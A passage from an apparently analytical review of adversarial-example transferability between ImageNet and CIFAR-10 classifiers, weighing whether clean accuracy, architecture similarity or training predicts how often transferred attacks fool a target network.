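| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 36.5% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 33.6% | 86.3% | 76.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 17.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% |
| Swin | 83.2% to 86.3% | 15.7% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| ViT | 74.4% to 85.8% | 7.5% | 50.1% | (source) |

ViT is the original vision transformer, and Swin is a later one that relates patches to each other within small windows. Both come in several sizes and were trained in different ways, so the table gives the range of accuracies for each, leaving out versions with adversarial training. I-FGSM is the basic iterative attack. PGN looks for a perturbation around which the loss stays high, so that small changes to the perturbation matter less. ATT, an attack for transformers, rescales the gradient in each layer.

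With ResNet-50 as the source, more accurate targets make fewer errors, almost without exception. The rank correlation between accuracy and errors over the five targets is −0.9 if ViT and Swin have the accuracies that Zheng and colleagues list for their base-sized versions, 81.1% and 85.2%. It is −1.0 if ViT is more accurate than Swin, and −0.7 if ViT is one of the versions trained only on standard ImageNet, which reach about 75%. The order of the five targets by error is the same for all 27 gradient-based attacks on ResNet-50 that the review covers.

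These 27 results are far from independent, since they share the images, the source and the targets. Sampling error is a smaller problem, because with 1,000 images, an error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. When Zheng and colleagues repeated attacks on five random sets of 1,000 images, the overall success rates hardly changed. Having only five models in the table matters more than sampling error. The three less accurate models are convolutional, like the source, and the other two are transformers, so any effect of accuracy is confounded with architecture.

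These error rates also include images that the target misclassified from the start. The weakest attack in the table limits how much this can matter. If images that a model gets wrong stay wrong under attack, its clean error rate c can't be higher than its error rate under I-FGSM. The transfer rate under a stronger attack with total error rate a is

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

The transfer rate is largest when c is zero and smallest when c is at its upper limit. Under PGN, it is therefore between 82.2% and 88.7% for VGG-16, between 79.4% and 86.3% for MobileNet-v2, and between 82.4% and 85.5% for Inception-v3. It is at most 73.6% for Swin and at most 50.1% for ViT, so the two transformers are more resistant by this measure too. But the ranges for the three convolutional networks overlap, so the PGN results don't show that Inception-v3's extra six points of accuracy make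 it any more resistant.

### Four transformers against an ensemble

A more demanding test in the same benchmark uses an ensemble attack, which computes one perturbation against four source models at once (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). Under the baseline version of this attack, four transformers have error rates of 32.2% (ViT), 52.6% (PiT), 65.3% (Swin) and 67.5% (Visformer).

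Errors on clean images can't explain this spread. Under I-FGSM from ResNet-50, PiT misclassified 11.7% of the images, Visformer 14.4% and Swin 15.7%. Even if the models had already misclassified all of those images before the attack, the ensemble's transfer rate would be at least 46.3% on PiT, 62.0% on Visformer and 58.8% on Swin. On ViT, it can't exceed 32.2%.

Could a difference in accuracy explain it? Both lists of accuracies include ViT and Swin, but neither includes PiT or Visformer. The ViTs that Liu and colleagues list without adversarial training have accuracies from 74.4% to 85.8%. The most accurate first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 14 million images. The ViT in the benchmark is probably one of the more accurate ones, because it classified at least 92.5% of the images correctly under I-FGSM, which would be surprising for a model that gets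 only 75% of ordinary validation images right.

The accuracy explanation fares best when we compare the most accurate ViT on the list, at 85.8%, with the least accurate Swin, at 83.2%. ViT then leads by 2.6 points, although a smaller Swin than any on the list could widen the lead. To explain the gap in errors, each of those points would have to reduce errors by almost 13 points. By comparison, when Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 alone with their default method, iterative FGSM with momentum, VGG-16 misclassified 57.9% of the resulting images and Inception-v3 37.4%. That is about 3.5 points fewer errors for each point of accuracy, before any correction for clean errors. The two attacks differ in strength, so the slopes needn't be equal, but for the explanation to hold, accuracy would have to be several times as effective among the transformers as among the convolutional networks.

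Higher accuracy may well contribute to ViT's lower error rate. But if this ViT was trained on ImageNet-21K, it was also trained on about ten times as many images as a network that used the standard set. The ensemble test uses the same attack on every model, but the models differ in architecture, training data and accuracy all at once, so the test can't separate the effects of these differences.

### The same targets with a different source

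In the last column of the table, the targets are the same but the source is ViT. Swin, the most accurate of the four remaining targets, makes the most errors. Across these four, the rank correlation between accuracy and errors is −1.0 for either attack when ResNet-50 is the source, but +0.2 for ATT when ViT is the source.

Clean errors can't explain this reversal either. With the same limits as before, ATT's transfer rate is at least 78.2% on Swin and at most 63.0% on Inception-v3. PGN's transfer rate from ResNet-50 is at most 73.6% on Swin and at least 82.4% on Inception-v3. Swin's clean accuracy was the same in both tests.

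ATT is one of the less favourable cases for accurate targets. Wang and colleagues report nine attacks computed on ViT itself, and the correlation over the same four targets is −0.8 for five attacks, −0.4 for two, and positive for the other two. The most stable result is that VGG-16, at the lower end of the accuracy range, makes the most errors of the four under seven of the nine attacks. Swin makes more errors than Inception-v3 under eight of the nine, though by less than 1.5 points in two cases.

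With both sources, the least accurate networks in this group are usually the easiest to fool. Among the more accurate ones, clean accuracy predicts vulnerability poorly unless we also know the source. Swin was harder to fool than Inception-v3 in the ResNet-50 tests, but easier in most of the ViT tests. Swin and ViT probably share more weaknesses because both are transformers, but these tables can't show which shared property is responsible.

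### ARES-Bench

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models, 36 of them without adversarial training. Their transfer tests used a smaller perturbation budget of 8/255 and several attacks, mainly VMI-FGSM, which stabilises the gradient by also computing it at nearby points.

They found that transformers generally resisted transferred examples much better than convolutional networks did, and that ViTs were generally the most resistant. The other four transfer attacks they tried also left ViTs ahead. Their ViTs are not especially accurate as a group, however:

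| Models | Trained on standard ImageNet only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, three sizes | 74.4% to 75.8% | 81.4% to 85.8% |
| Swin | 83.2% to 83.4% (two sizes) | 83.3% to 86.3% (three sizes) |
| ConvNeXt, three sizes | 83.2% to 84.3% | 84.6% to 86.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | not included |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. ViTs trained only on standard ImageNet are about eight points less accurate than ConvNeXts. If they still resist transferred attacks better, that would be strong evidence against accuracy as the main cause. But the finding that ViTs resist better covers them as a group, including the more accurate pretrained ones, so it may describe those better than the less accurate ones.

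The transfer comparison controls for the attack and the budget, and it includes many more models than the 2026 review, but it doesn't control for how the models were trained. Liu and colleagues note that recent networks such as ConvNeXt and Swin use most of the training techniques that their study examines for adversarial training, including blended images, random image transformations and softened labels. Older networks such as VGG typically don't use them. Swin and VGG therefore differ in training recipe as well as accuracy.

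The pretrained versions offer a better comparison, because accuracy rises while the architecture stays the same. ImageNet-21K pretraining raised the accuracy of the base-size ViT from 75.8% to 84.6% and that of the base-size Swin from 83.4% to 85.1%. Under AutoAttack, a strong set of white-box attacks, it made ViTs more robust but Swins less robust. This is only a white-box result, but it is a reason not to treat a correlation across different designs as an effect of accuracy.

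ARES-Bench also identifies ConvNeXts as the best source models. They are the most accurate convolutional networks in the benchmark, unlike the VGG networks that were the best sources in 2018. Attackers can use accurate models too, so results from attacks that use only ResNet-50 as the source may make accurate targets look safer than they would be against a better source.

### BlackboxBench

In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues took three sizes each of ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin and tested all 144 source-target pairs, including each model with itself. The perturbation budget was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 8 levels out of 255. They concluded that attack success depends heavily on how well the source and target align "rather than the target model individually".

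They base their conclusion partly on the finding that newer convolutional networks and transformers are no safer than ResNets when source and target are the same model. This is weak evidence, because at this budget a white-box attack succeeds against all 12 networks and so can't reveal differences between them. To find out whether the target matters, we would have to average each target's errors over the same set of other sources and compare the averages.

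The results for different source and target models support the conclusion better. The best source from another family depended on the target, and for ResNets it was ConvNeXt. Transfer was also high between ConvNeXt and Swin, although one uses convolutions and the other attention. Zheng and colleagues then compared the perturbations that attacks produce on each model and found that transfer was higher between models with similar perturbations. Clean accuracy doesn't measure this similarity, because two models can have the same accuracy but be vulnerable to different perturbations.

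Their query attacks are a useful contrast because most of them don't need a source model. These attacks generally needed more queries per success against ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 (both above 81% accuracy) than against ResNet-50 (76.1%) and VGG-19 (74.2%). Inception-v3 (77.3%) was sometimes as hard to fool as the two newer models, so accuracy didn't determine the order here either. The target's own properties clearly matter in query attacks. They also matter in transfer attacks, but there the fit between source and target can outweigh them.

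One difficulty in comparing transfer rates from BlackboxBench with those from the 2026 review is that Zheng and colleagues define transfer as any change in the target's prediction. This includes changes from one wrong class to another and from a wrong class to the correct one. Less accurate models have more images on which these changes can happen. If the experiments follow the definition, the rates may overstate the share of an inaccurate model's correct predictions that an attack makes wrong.

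### A study with the opposite result

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) reports the clearest numbers against the protective effect of accuracy. Klause and Bunzel tested 20 convolutional networks with 14 attack settings and calculated the attacks' mean success rate against each one. The rate was lowest for SqueezeNet, a very small network designed for phones and similar devices, at 68.0%, and highest for RegNet_X_32GF, a large network, at 87.3%. They concluded that simpler networks resist transferred attacks better.

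Seven of the 20 architectures also appear in ARES-Bench with a clean accuracy, although the exact trained versions may differ:

| Target | Clean accuracy | Mean success rate reported for transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 76.4% |
| VGG-19 | 72.2% | 77.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.7% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 83.3% |
| DenseNet-201 | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 85.9% |
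| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 86.7% |

The rank correlation between accuracy and reported attack success rate is +0.99. It stays the same or rises slightly after adding AlexNet (57% accuracy, 70.9% success rate) and VGG-19 with batch normalisation (74.2% and 78.5%). Taken at face value, these figures imply that more accurate networks are almost always more vulnerable.

But there are good reasons to doubt that the figures count successful attacks. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool both look for the smallest perturbation that fools the source model, and Carlini–Wagner transferred worst in the experiments by Su and colleagues. Yet Klause and Bunzel report mean transfer success rates of 92% to 93% for these two methods, compared with 64% for untargeted FGSM and 46% for untargeted PGD. The rates for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool are even higher than the paper's average success rate of about 87% for attacks on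 the source models themselves.

The targeted results are also surprising. The reported transfer success rates are 83% for targeted FGSM and 75% for targeted PGD, both well above the rates for the untargeted versions, although targeted attacks are harder. Wang and colleagues tested four input-transformation attacks designed for targeted transfer. With 300 steps and a budget of 16/255, their success rates from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 ranged from 6.2% to 64.2%. An average of 83% across many networks would be extraordinary for targeted FGSM, which takes only one step.

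All of this would make sense if the figures gave the share of images on which the transferred attack failed. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool examples would then have fooled other networks about 7% or 8% of the time, and the untargeted PGD examples about 54%. Targeted attacks would transfer less than untargeted ones. Klause and Bunzel name AlexNet as the source whose examples transfer best for eight of the 14 attacks, but on this reading its examples would transfer worst for those eight. That would agree with Rozsa and colleagues, who found that examples from AlexNet almost never fooled another network.

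This reading is an inference from the numbers, and it also needs an explanation of how clean errors were counted. If ResNet-152's rate of 86.7% were the share of all images still classified correctly under attack, the test images would have to be easier than usual, because the network's clean accuracy is 78.2%. Alternatively, the count may have excluded images that the network misclassified before the attack, or recorded whether the prediction changed. The text and the tables also disagree about untargeted PGD. The per-network success rates in the text are between 75% and 92%, but the mean in the table is 46%, which is too low to be an average of those rates.

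If the figures do count failures, the correlation would change from +0.99 to −0.99, and the study would be the strongest evidence here that more accurate networks resist transferred attacks better. SqueezeNet would be the most vulnerable of the 20 networks and the large RegNet the most resistant. The study shouldn't serve as evidence for either side until someone checks the original counts.

Klause and Bunzel mainly tested whether transfer succeeds more often between networks with similar internal activity. They measured this similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and found values between 0.32 and 0.57 for different networks. No attack showed a consistent correlation between similarity and transfer across all networks. A decision tree given the similarity scores and the numbers of layers predicted transfer for Carlini–Wagner and the gradient-free attacks with a mean squared error close to zero.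 But the reported rates for these attacks varied between networks by only about three percentage points, so always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of roughly 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tree's low error is therefore only weak evidence that similarity helps predict transfer.

The per-network averages include printed figures for several sizes of each design, which the other benchmarks mostly lack. The reported rate rises from 79.1% for ResNet-18 to 86.7% for ResNet-152, and from 80.2% for the smallest RegNet to 87.3% for the largest. The VGG and DenseNet rates also increase with depth, so the trend isn't only a difference between old and new architectures. However, each average mixes 14 attack settings and many sources, including close relatives of the target. A larger network could better resist examples from most sources and still be easily fooled by examples from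 a network of its own design, and the average wouldn't show this.

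## When does accuracy fail to protect against similar networks?

Higher clean accuracy gives little protection when the attacker's source model closely resembles the target. Two ImageNet networks with almost the same accuracy can differ by more than 20 percentage points in how often the same attack fools them, and the network from the source's model family is usually more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, some of the least accurate networks are the most resistant to attacks made with accurate source models.

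### Three model families on ImageNet

The clearest early measurements come from Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They took two networks from each of three families, ResNet, VGG and DenseNet. The VGG networks used batch normalisation, which standardises the signals between layers, and in the DenseNets each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They used 5,000 images that every network classified correctly, so clean errors can't distort the results. The attack was iterative FGSM, with five steps of 5/255 each and a perturbation budget of 15/255.

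The table gives the percentage of images on which each source's examples fooled each target. The networks come from the software library PyTorch, and the clean accuracies in the top row come from its documentation, *Models and pre-trained weights*. Bold figures mark pairs from the same family.

| Source | ResNet-18 (69.8%) | VGG-13 (71.6%) | VGG-16 (73.4%) | DenseNet-121 (74.4%) | DenseNet-161 (77.1%) | ResNet-101 (77.4%) |
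|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 58.0 | 51.7 | 49.2 | 35.8 | **43.4** |
| VGG-13 | 26.8 | – | **90.7** | 15.9 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| VGG-16 | 26.1 | **91.1** | – | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8 | 58.7 | 57.8 | – | **73.6** | 50.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 56.3 | 56.0 | 55.9 | **78.5** | – | 54.6 |
| ResNet-101 | **57.2** | 41.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 43.2 | – |

Without the bold figures, each source has four targets left. For five of the six sources, the more accurate targets make fewer errors on the transferred examples, with a rank correlation of −1.0. The exception is ResNet-101, at +0.6. With one-step FGSM at the same budget, the correlation is −1.0 for three sources and −0.8 for the other three. This is fairly good evidence that accuracy goes together with resistance among convolutional networks from different families, but it comes from only six networks, and some differences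 are tiny. The four figures for DenseNet-161 lie within 1.7 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Higher accuracy doesn't protect a network against adversarial examples made on another network in its family. Examples from DenseNet-121 fool ResNet-101 50.7% of the time and DenseNet-161 73.6% of the time, although the two targets differ in accuracy by only 0.2 points. The contrast is much larger for VGG-13, whose examples fool VGG-16 90.7% of the time, DenseNet-121 15.9% and ResNet-101 10.8%. VGG-16 is four points less accurate than ResNet-101 but only one point less accurate than DenseNet-121, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

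With VGG-13 as the source, switching to a less similar target network reduces errors more than switching to a more accurate one. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 adds 7.6 points of accuracy and reduces errors by 16 points. Going from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 adds only one point of accuracy but reduces errors by 75 points.

However, a network's family name is only a rough guide to similarity. Examples from ResNet-18 fool the much deeper ResNet-101 43.4% of the time, less often than they fool either VGG network. They fool the equally accurate DenseNet-161 35.8% of the time, less than 8 points below ResNet-101.

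The gap between similar and dissimilar targets is also larger for iterative attacks. With one-step FGSM, DenseNet-121's examples fool DenseNet-161 38.5% of the time and ResNet-101 34.4%, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 23 for the iterative attack. With VGG-13's examples, switching from one step to five raises the success rate on VGG-16 from 58.8% to 90.7% but lowers it on ResNet-101 from 14.8% to 10.8%. Kurakin and colleagues had suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source model. If so, these results suggest that similar networks share much of what the attack overfits to.

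### Accurate and inaccurate networks on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues compared two accurate networks with LeNet, a small convolutional network of an early design. The budget was 10/255, and the attack was again iterative FGSM with five steps:

| Source | LeNet (76.9%) | ResNet-20 (92.4%) | DenseNet (94.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | – | 30.8% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 24.9% | – | 85.9% |
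| DenseNet | 25.9% | 92.9% | – |

ResNet-20 and DenseNet each misclassify almost all adversarial examples made for the other, although they belong to different families. LeNet misclassifies only about a quarter of the same examples.

LeNet may be even more resistant than its measured transfer rates suggest. Wu and colleagues describe removing misclassified images only for ImageNet, and LeNet misclassifies 23.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. If the sample included such images and they stayed misclassified under attack, excluding them would lower LeNet's transfer rate to 2.3% for examples from ResNet-20 and 3.6% for examples from DenseNet. The same correction hardly changes the rates between the two accurate networks, ResNet-20 and DenseNet, which become 85.0% and 92.3%.

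LeNet, the least accurate network, is by far the safest target, whether we count raw errors or use the transfer rate. This is the opposite of the ImageNet result for unrelated networks. LeNet still isn't a sensible defence, because an attacker who knows about it can train another LeNet and use that as the source.

Among accurate networks on CIFAR-10, small differences in accuracy don't consistently predict resistance. Wu and colleagues also tested how one-step FGSM examples transfer among DenseNet and ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers, whose accuracies range from 92.4% to 93.8%. DenseNet, the most accurate, makes the most errors on examples from ResNet-20 (71.6%) and ResNet-44 (65.8%), but by far the fewest on those from ResNet-56 (40.3%).

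### Similar boundaries and one-way transfer

Wu and colleagues attribute these results to the position of the decision boundaries. An accurate classifier's boundaries must lie close to the true borders between classes, so any two accurate classifiers should have similar boundaries. An inaccurate classifier's boundaries lie elsewhere. An example that crosses one of DenseNet's boundaries is therefore likely to also cross one of ResNet-20's, but not one of LeNet's.

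This explanation also implies that accurate networks should be better sources of transferred adversarial examples. They tested this on ImageNet by attacking VGG-19 with examples from many networks outside the VGG family and comparing each source's success with its test error and number of parameters. The most successful sources had both a low error and few parameters. They report the same result for other targets.

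The six-network table supports the part about size better than the part about accuracy. ResNet-18 is the least accurate of the six, but its examples fool DenseNet-121 49.2% of the time, against 15.9% for those from the more accurate VGG-13. It is also far smaller, with 11.7 million parameters against 133.1 million. With VGG-13 as the target, the four sources from other families rank exactly by size:

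| Source | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Success on VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 million | 74.4% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 69.8% | 58.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.7 million | 77.1% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 77.4% | 41.6% |

ResNet-101 is the most accurate of these sources and also the weakest, but the other three are too close together to say much about their order.

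Experiments on MNIST gave similar results. Wu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with zero, two, four and eight hidden layers. At a budget of 40/255, FGSM examples from the network with no hidden layers fooled the others 63% to 64% of the time, compared with 29% to 31% for examples from the deepest network. In a small exception on CIFAR-10, examples from ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-20 slightly more often than those from ResNet-44 did. Wu and colleagues advise attackers not to use deep source models but say they can't fully explain the effect.

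They also argue that similar boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer isn't. DenseNet-121's adversarial examples fool VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but VGG-13's fool DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time.

Two different things could cause this imbalance. VGG-13 might be an easy target, or it might be a poor source. The two ResNets let us check, because they can attack both networks and receive attacks from both:

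| | VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on examples from ResNet-18 | 58.0% | 49.2% |
| Errors on examples from ResNet-101 | 41.6% | 46.9% |
| Success of its own examples on ResNet-18 | 26.8% | 63.8% |
| Success of its own examples on ResNet-101 | 10.8% | 50.7% |

VGG-13 and DenseNet-121 are about equally vulnerable as targets but very different as sources, so most of the imbalance comes from VGG-13 being a poor source. This limits the objection, because two networks can share many weaknesses even if an attack computed on one of them is bad at finding the shared ones.

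The poor performance of the VGG sources is surprising, because Su and colleagues found in the same year that VGG examples transferred best. They used larger perturbation budgets, starting at 25.5/255. Their VGG-16 also probably lacked batch normalisation, since its accuracy of 71.5% is closer to the 71.6% that PyTorch lists for the version without it than to the 73.4% for the version with it. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither group tested them separately.

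Wu and colleagues suspected that noise in the source's gradients was limiting transfer. A gradient can change erratically between nearly identical images, and these fluctuations are specific to one network. Their "variance-reduced" attack therefore adds random noise to the image several times at each step and averages the resulting gradients. Both versions of the attack in the next comparison calculated 100 gradients per image, at a budget of 15/255:

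| Source and target | Iterative FGSM | With averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 to ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| VGG-13 to VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Averaging gradients more than doubles the success of VGG-13's examples on ResNet-152, but they still fool VGG-19 almost three times as often as they fool ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10, averaging raises DenseNet's error rate on ResNet-20's examples from 85.9% to 97.6%, but raises LeNet's only from 24.9% to 26.9%. Gradient noise may therefore explain part of the asymmetry, but removing much of it doesn't make unrelated networks as vulnerable as closely related ones.

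### Sixty-nine networks of similar accuracy

Holding accuracy nearly constant separates similarity from accuracy more systematically. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) chose 69 ImageNet networks with clean accuracies between 79% and 83%. They excluded networks trained on extra data or on another network's outputs, and those with unusually small or large input images. They attacked every network on 5,000 validation images, using 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

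For each pair of networks A and B, they calculated a score called SAT, short for Similarity by Attack Transferability:

$$\text{SAT}(A,B) = \ln \max\left\{ \varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2\,|X_{AB}|} \sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \Big( \mathbb{1}[A(x_B) \neq y] + \mathbb{1}[B(x_A) \neq y] \Big) \right\}$$

Here X_AB is the set of images that both networks classify correctly before the attack, and x_A and x_B are the versions of image x crafted on A and B. Each bracket equals 1 if the target misclassifies the image and 0 otherwise. The constant ε_s is a small number that prevents a logarithm of zero, and is not the perturbation budget. The score is the natural logarithm of the average of the two transfer rates, with the rates in per cent. If each network misclassifies every example crafted on the other, the score is ln 100, or about 4.6.

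To see what affects the score, Hwang and colleagues also trained or collected many versions of two designs, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer called ViT-S. The percentages in brackets convert each mean score back into a transfer rate:

| Difference between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting parameters only | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
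| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across the 69 architectures, the mean score is 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. These scores are means of logarithms, so the ordinary average rates are probably somewhat higher. All 69 networks have similar accuracy, so accuracy is unlikely to explain why transfer is so much lower between them than between two copies of ResNet-50. An attacker who trains a copy of the target with the same method could expect to fool it more than half the time, even with this small budget and a basic attack.

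The table also shows that the similarity between networks depends on training as well as architecture. The versions with different training methods include networks trained on blended images and one trained with a very large set of unlabelled images. For ResNet-50, changing the training method lowers the score by 0.96, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by a further 0.54. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture contributes more to diversity than training does. But as they acknowledge, the 69 networks also differ partly in how they were trained, so the value of 2.73 reflects both differences. Measuring the effect of architecture alone would require training all 69 designs with the same method.

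Next they sorted the networks into ten clusters, so that networks within a cluster had higher scores with each other than with the rest:

| Cluster | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | patches of 16 by 16 pixels, same resolution in every layer | ViT-S, DeiT-S, ConViT-B |
| 2 | patches of 4 by 4 pixels, mostly transformers | Swin-T, Twins-SVT-S, ConvNeXt-T |
| 3 | transformers that shrink the image early | PiT-S, XCiT-M24, Visformer-S |
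| 4 and 5 | convolutional networks with some attention layers | HaloNet-50, BoTNet-26, SE-BoTNet-33 |
| 6 | ResNets and related designs | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Xception-65 |
| 7 | designs from automated search | EfficientNet-B2, RegNetY-32 |
| 8 and 9 | mixed | NFNet-L0, ResNeSt-50, HRNet-W32 |
| 10 | convolutional networks, mostly with "leaky ReLU" units | CSPResNet-50, CSPDarkNet-53 |

Some clusters contain both convolutional networks and transformers. The convolutional network ConvNeXt-T is in the same cluster as the transformer Swin-T, which agrees with the high transfer Zheng and colleagues found between ConvNeXt and Swin. Cluster 9 is mostly convolutional but includes a vision transformer with 32-by-32-pixel patches. However, Hwang and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten in advance, so the exact borders between them shouldn't carry much weight.

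Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 design features and trained a regression model to predict two networks' similarity score from the features on which they differed. The basic type of architecture (such as convolutional network or transformer) mattered most. The design of the first layers and the size of the input image mattered about as much as the normalisation method, the activation function and the use of attention. Finer choices, such as a kind of convolution that needs less computation, made little difference. The importance of image size may be partly an artefact, because Hwang and colleagues resized adversarial images for targets with a different input size, and Su and colleagues found that resizing weakens attacks considerably.

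The choice of attack probably matters less for these scores, because scores from PGD and the much stronger AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98 on eight of the networks.

For judging how safe a particular target is, the score has one serious drawback, because it averages the two directions. Take DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 from the experiments of Wu and colleagues, with transfer rates of 58.7% and 15.9%. Their average is 37.3%, so the score is

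$$\ln\left(\frac{58.7 + 15.9}{2}\right) = \ln 37.3 \approx 3.62$$

Two networks that each fool the other 37.3% of the time would also score 3.62, so one can't infer from that score that attacks from DenseNet-121 will usually succeed against VGG-13 while attacks in the other direction will usually fail. Hwang and colleagues also tried a one-sided version of the score that uses only the examples crafted on one of the two networks. Its correlation with the full score was 0.82, which leaves about a third of the variance unexplained.

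### Convolutional networks against transformers

If the type of architecture matters most, transfer should be especially low between convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViTs). Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) tested this on ImageNet in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, using three ViTs, two conventional ResNets and two BiT models. BiT ("Big Transfer") models are convolutional networks pretrained on a very large dataset, as these ViTs were. For every pair, they chose 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly, ran three attacks at a budget of about 16/255 and reported the highest transfer rate.

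Their models include two targets of almost identical accuracy, a large ViT with 512-pixel input images (85.4%) and the larger BiT (85.3%):

| Source | Transfer to the 512-pixel ViT | Transfer to the larger BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16, 224-pixel images | 64.5% | 26.9% |
| ViT-B-16 | 39.6% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.7% | 24.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 26.8% |
| Smaller BiT | 11.8% | 24.9% |

The ViT and the BiT are equally resistant to attacks from the two ResNets, as we would expect if accuracy determined resistance. But the ViT is more vulnerable than the BiT to attacks from other ViTs, and the BiT is more vulnerable to attacks from the smaller BiT, so which target is more resistant depends on the source of the attack.

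Mahmood and colleagues concluded that transfer between model families is generally low. Transfer between the two ResNets was 87% in one direction and 89% in the other, but ResNet examples fooled the ViTs only 19% to 27% of the time. ViT examples fooled the ResNets 23% to 44% of the time. The lowest rates, between 8% and 14%, were for BiT examples tested on ViTs.

They also found exceptions within families. Examples from each of the two BiT models fooled the other only 25% to 28% of the time, and examples from the 512-pixel ViT fooled ViT-B-16 no more often than they fooled ResNet-50. The difference in input size may have weakened the ViT attack, for the same reason as in the study by Hwang and colleagues.

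On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues tested eight networks at a budget of about 8/255. For examples from their most accurate network, ViT-L-16, the transfer rates to the other seven rise with the target's accuracy:

| Target | Clean accuracy | Transfer from ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 92.8% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-164 | 93.8% | 14.8% |
| Smaller BiT | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| ViT–ResNet hybrid | 98.6% | 30.3% |
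| ViT-B-32 | 98.6% | 55.6% |
| Larger BiT | 98.7% | 44.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 98.9% | 78.4% |

The rank correlation is +0.88, and clean errors can't be the cause, because both networks in each pair classified all the images correctly. This looks like the LeNet result on a larger scale, but the cause may be shared pretraining rather than accuracy. The ViT and BiT models learned from the same kind of large dataset before CIFAR-10, which could have given these more accurate networks similar weaknesses. The conventional ResNets apparently did not have this pretraining.

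These results are also a problem for the view that accurate networks are vulnerable to each other because their decision boundaries are alike, since high accuracy in both networks is evidently not enough for an attack to transfer. The smaller BiT and ViT-L-16 are both more accurate than any CIFAR-10 network that Wu and colleagues tested, yet only 5.7% of the adversarial examples made on the BiT fooled the ViT, while 42.5% of those made on the ViT fooled the BiT.

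Similar design and training affect transfer more reliably than accuracy does. Mahmood and colleagues trained a second copy of each CIFAR-10 network and used it to generate adversarial examples. Each original network misclassified between 85.7% and 100% of the examples from its copy. A copy was not always the best source, though. ResNet-164 misclassified 87.2% of the examples from ResNet-56 and 85.7% of those from its own copy.

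### Did the attacks or the models cause the low transfer?

Low transfer between two types of network could mean that they share few weaknesses, or that ordinary attacks don't find the shared ones. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, argued for the second explanation. Using iterative FGSM with momentum at a budget of 16/255, they first found that examples from a large version of the vision transformer DeiT transferred less well than examples from a version with one seventeenth of its parameters. Earlier studies had also found that larger, more accurate transformers were poor sources, which seemed to suggest that other networks didn't share their weaknesses.

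Naseer and colleagues blamed the way attacks use vision transformers, which process an image in a series of blocks. Alongside the image patches, a vision transformer carries a "class token", a list of numbers that gathers information about the whole image. After the last block, a final layer computes the class scores from this token. An ordinary attack raises the loss of this final prediction only, so it makes little direct use of what the earlier blocks have learned.

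Their attack applies the final layer to the class token after every block. If f₁ to fₙ are the blocks and g is the final layer, the k-th classifier is

$$F_k(x) = g\big(f_k(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n$$

One transformer thus provides n classifiers, and the attacker looks for a perturbation that raises the loss of all of them. But the final layer was trained only on the last block's class token, so in the DeiT models, the classifiers from the first six blocks had almost zero accuracy. Naseer and colleagues therefore trained a small extra module for each block to convert its tokens into a form that the final layer can use. The resulting attacks transferred much better to both convolutional networks and other transformers, especially when the source model was large.

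*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) criticised the method on practical grounds. Many transformers don't have enough class tokens for it, and training the extra modules takes time and requires the ImageNet training images. Naseer and colleagues had partly anticipated the first problem by suggesting that the average of the patch tokens can replace a missing class token. Even if the method is inconvenient for attackers, it can still show that the ordinary attack was what limited transfer.

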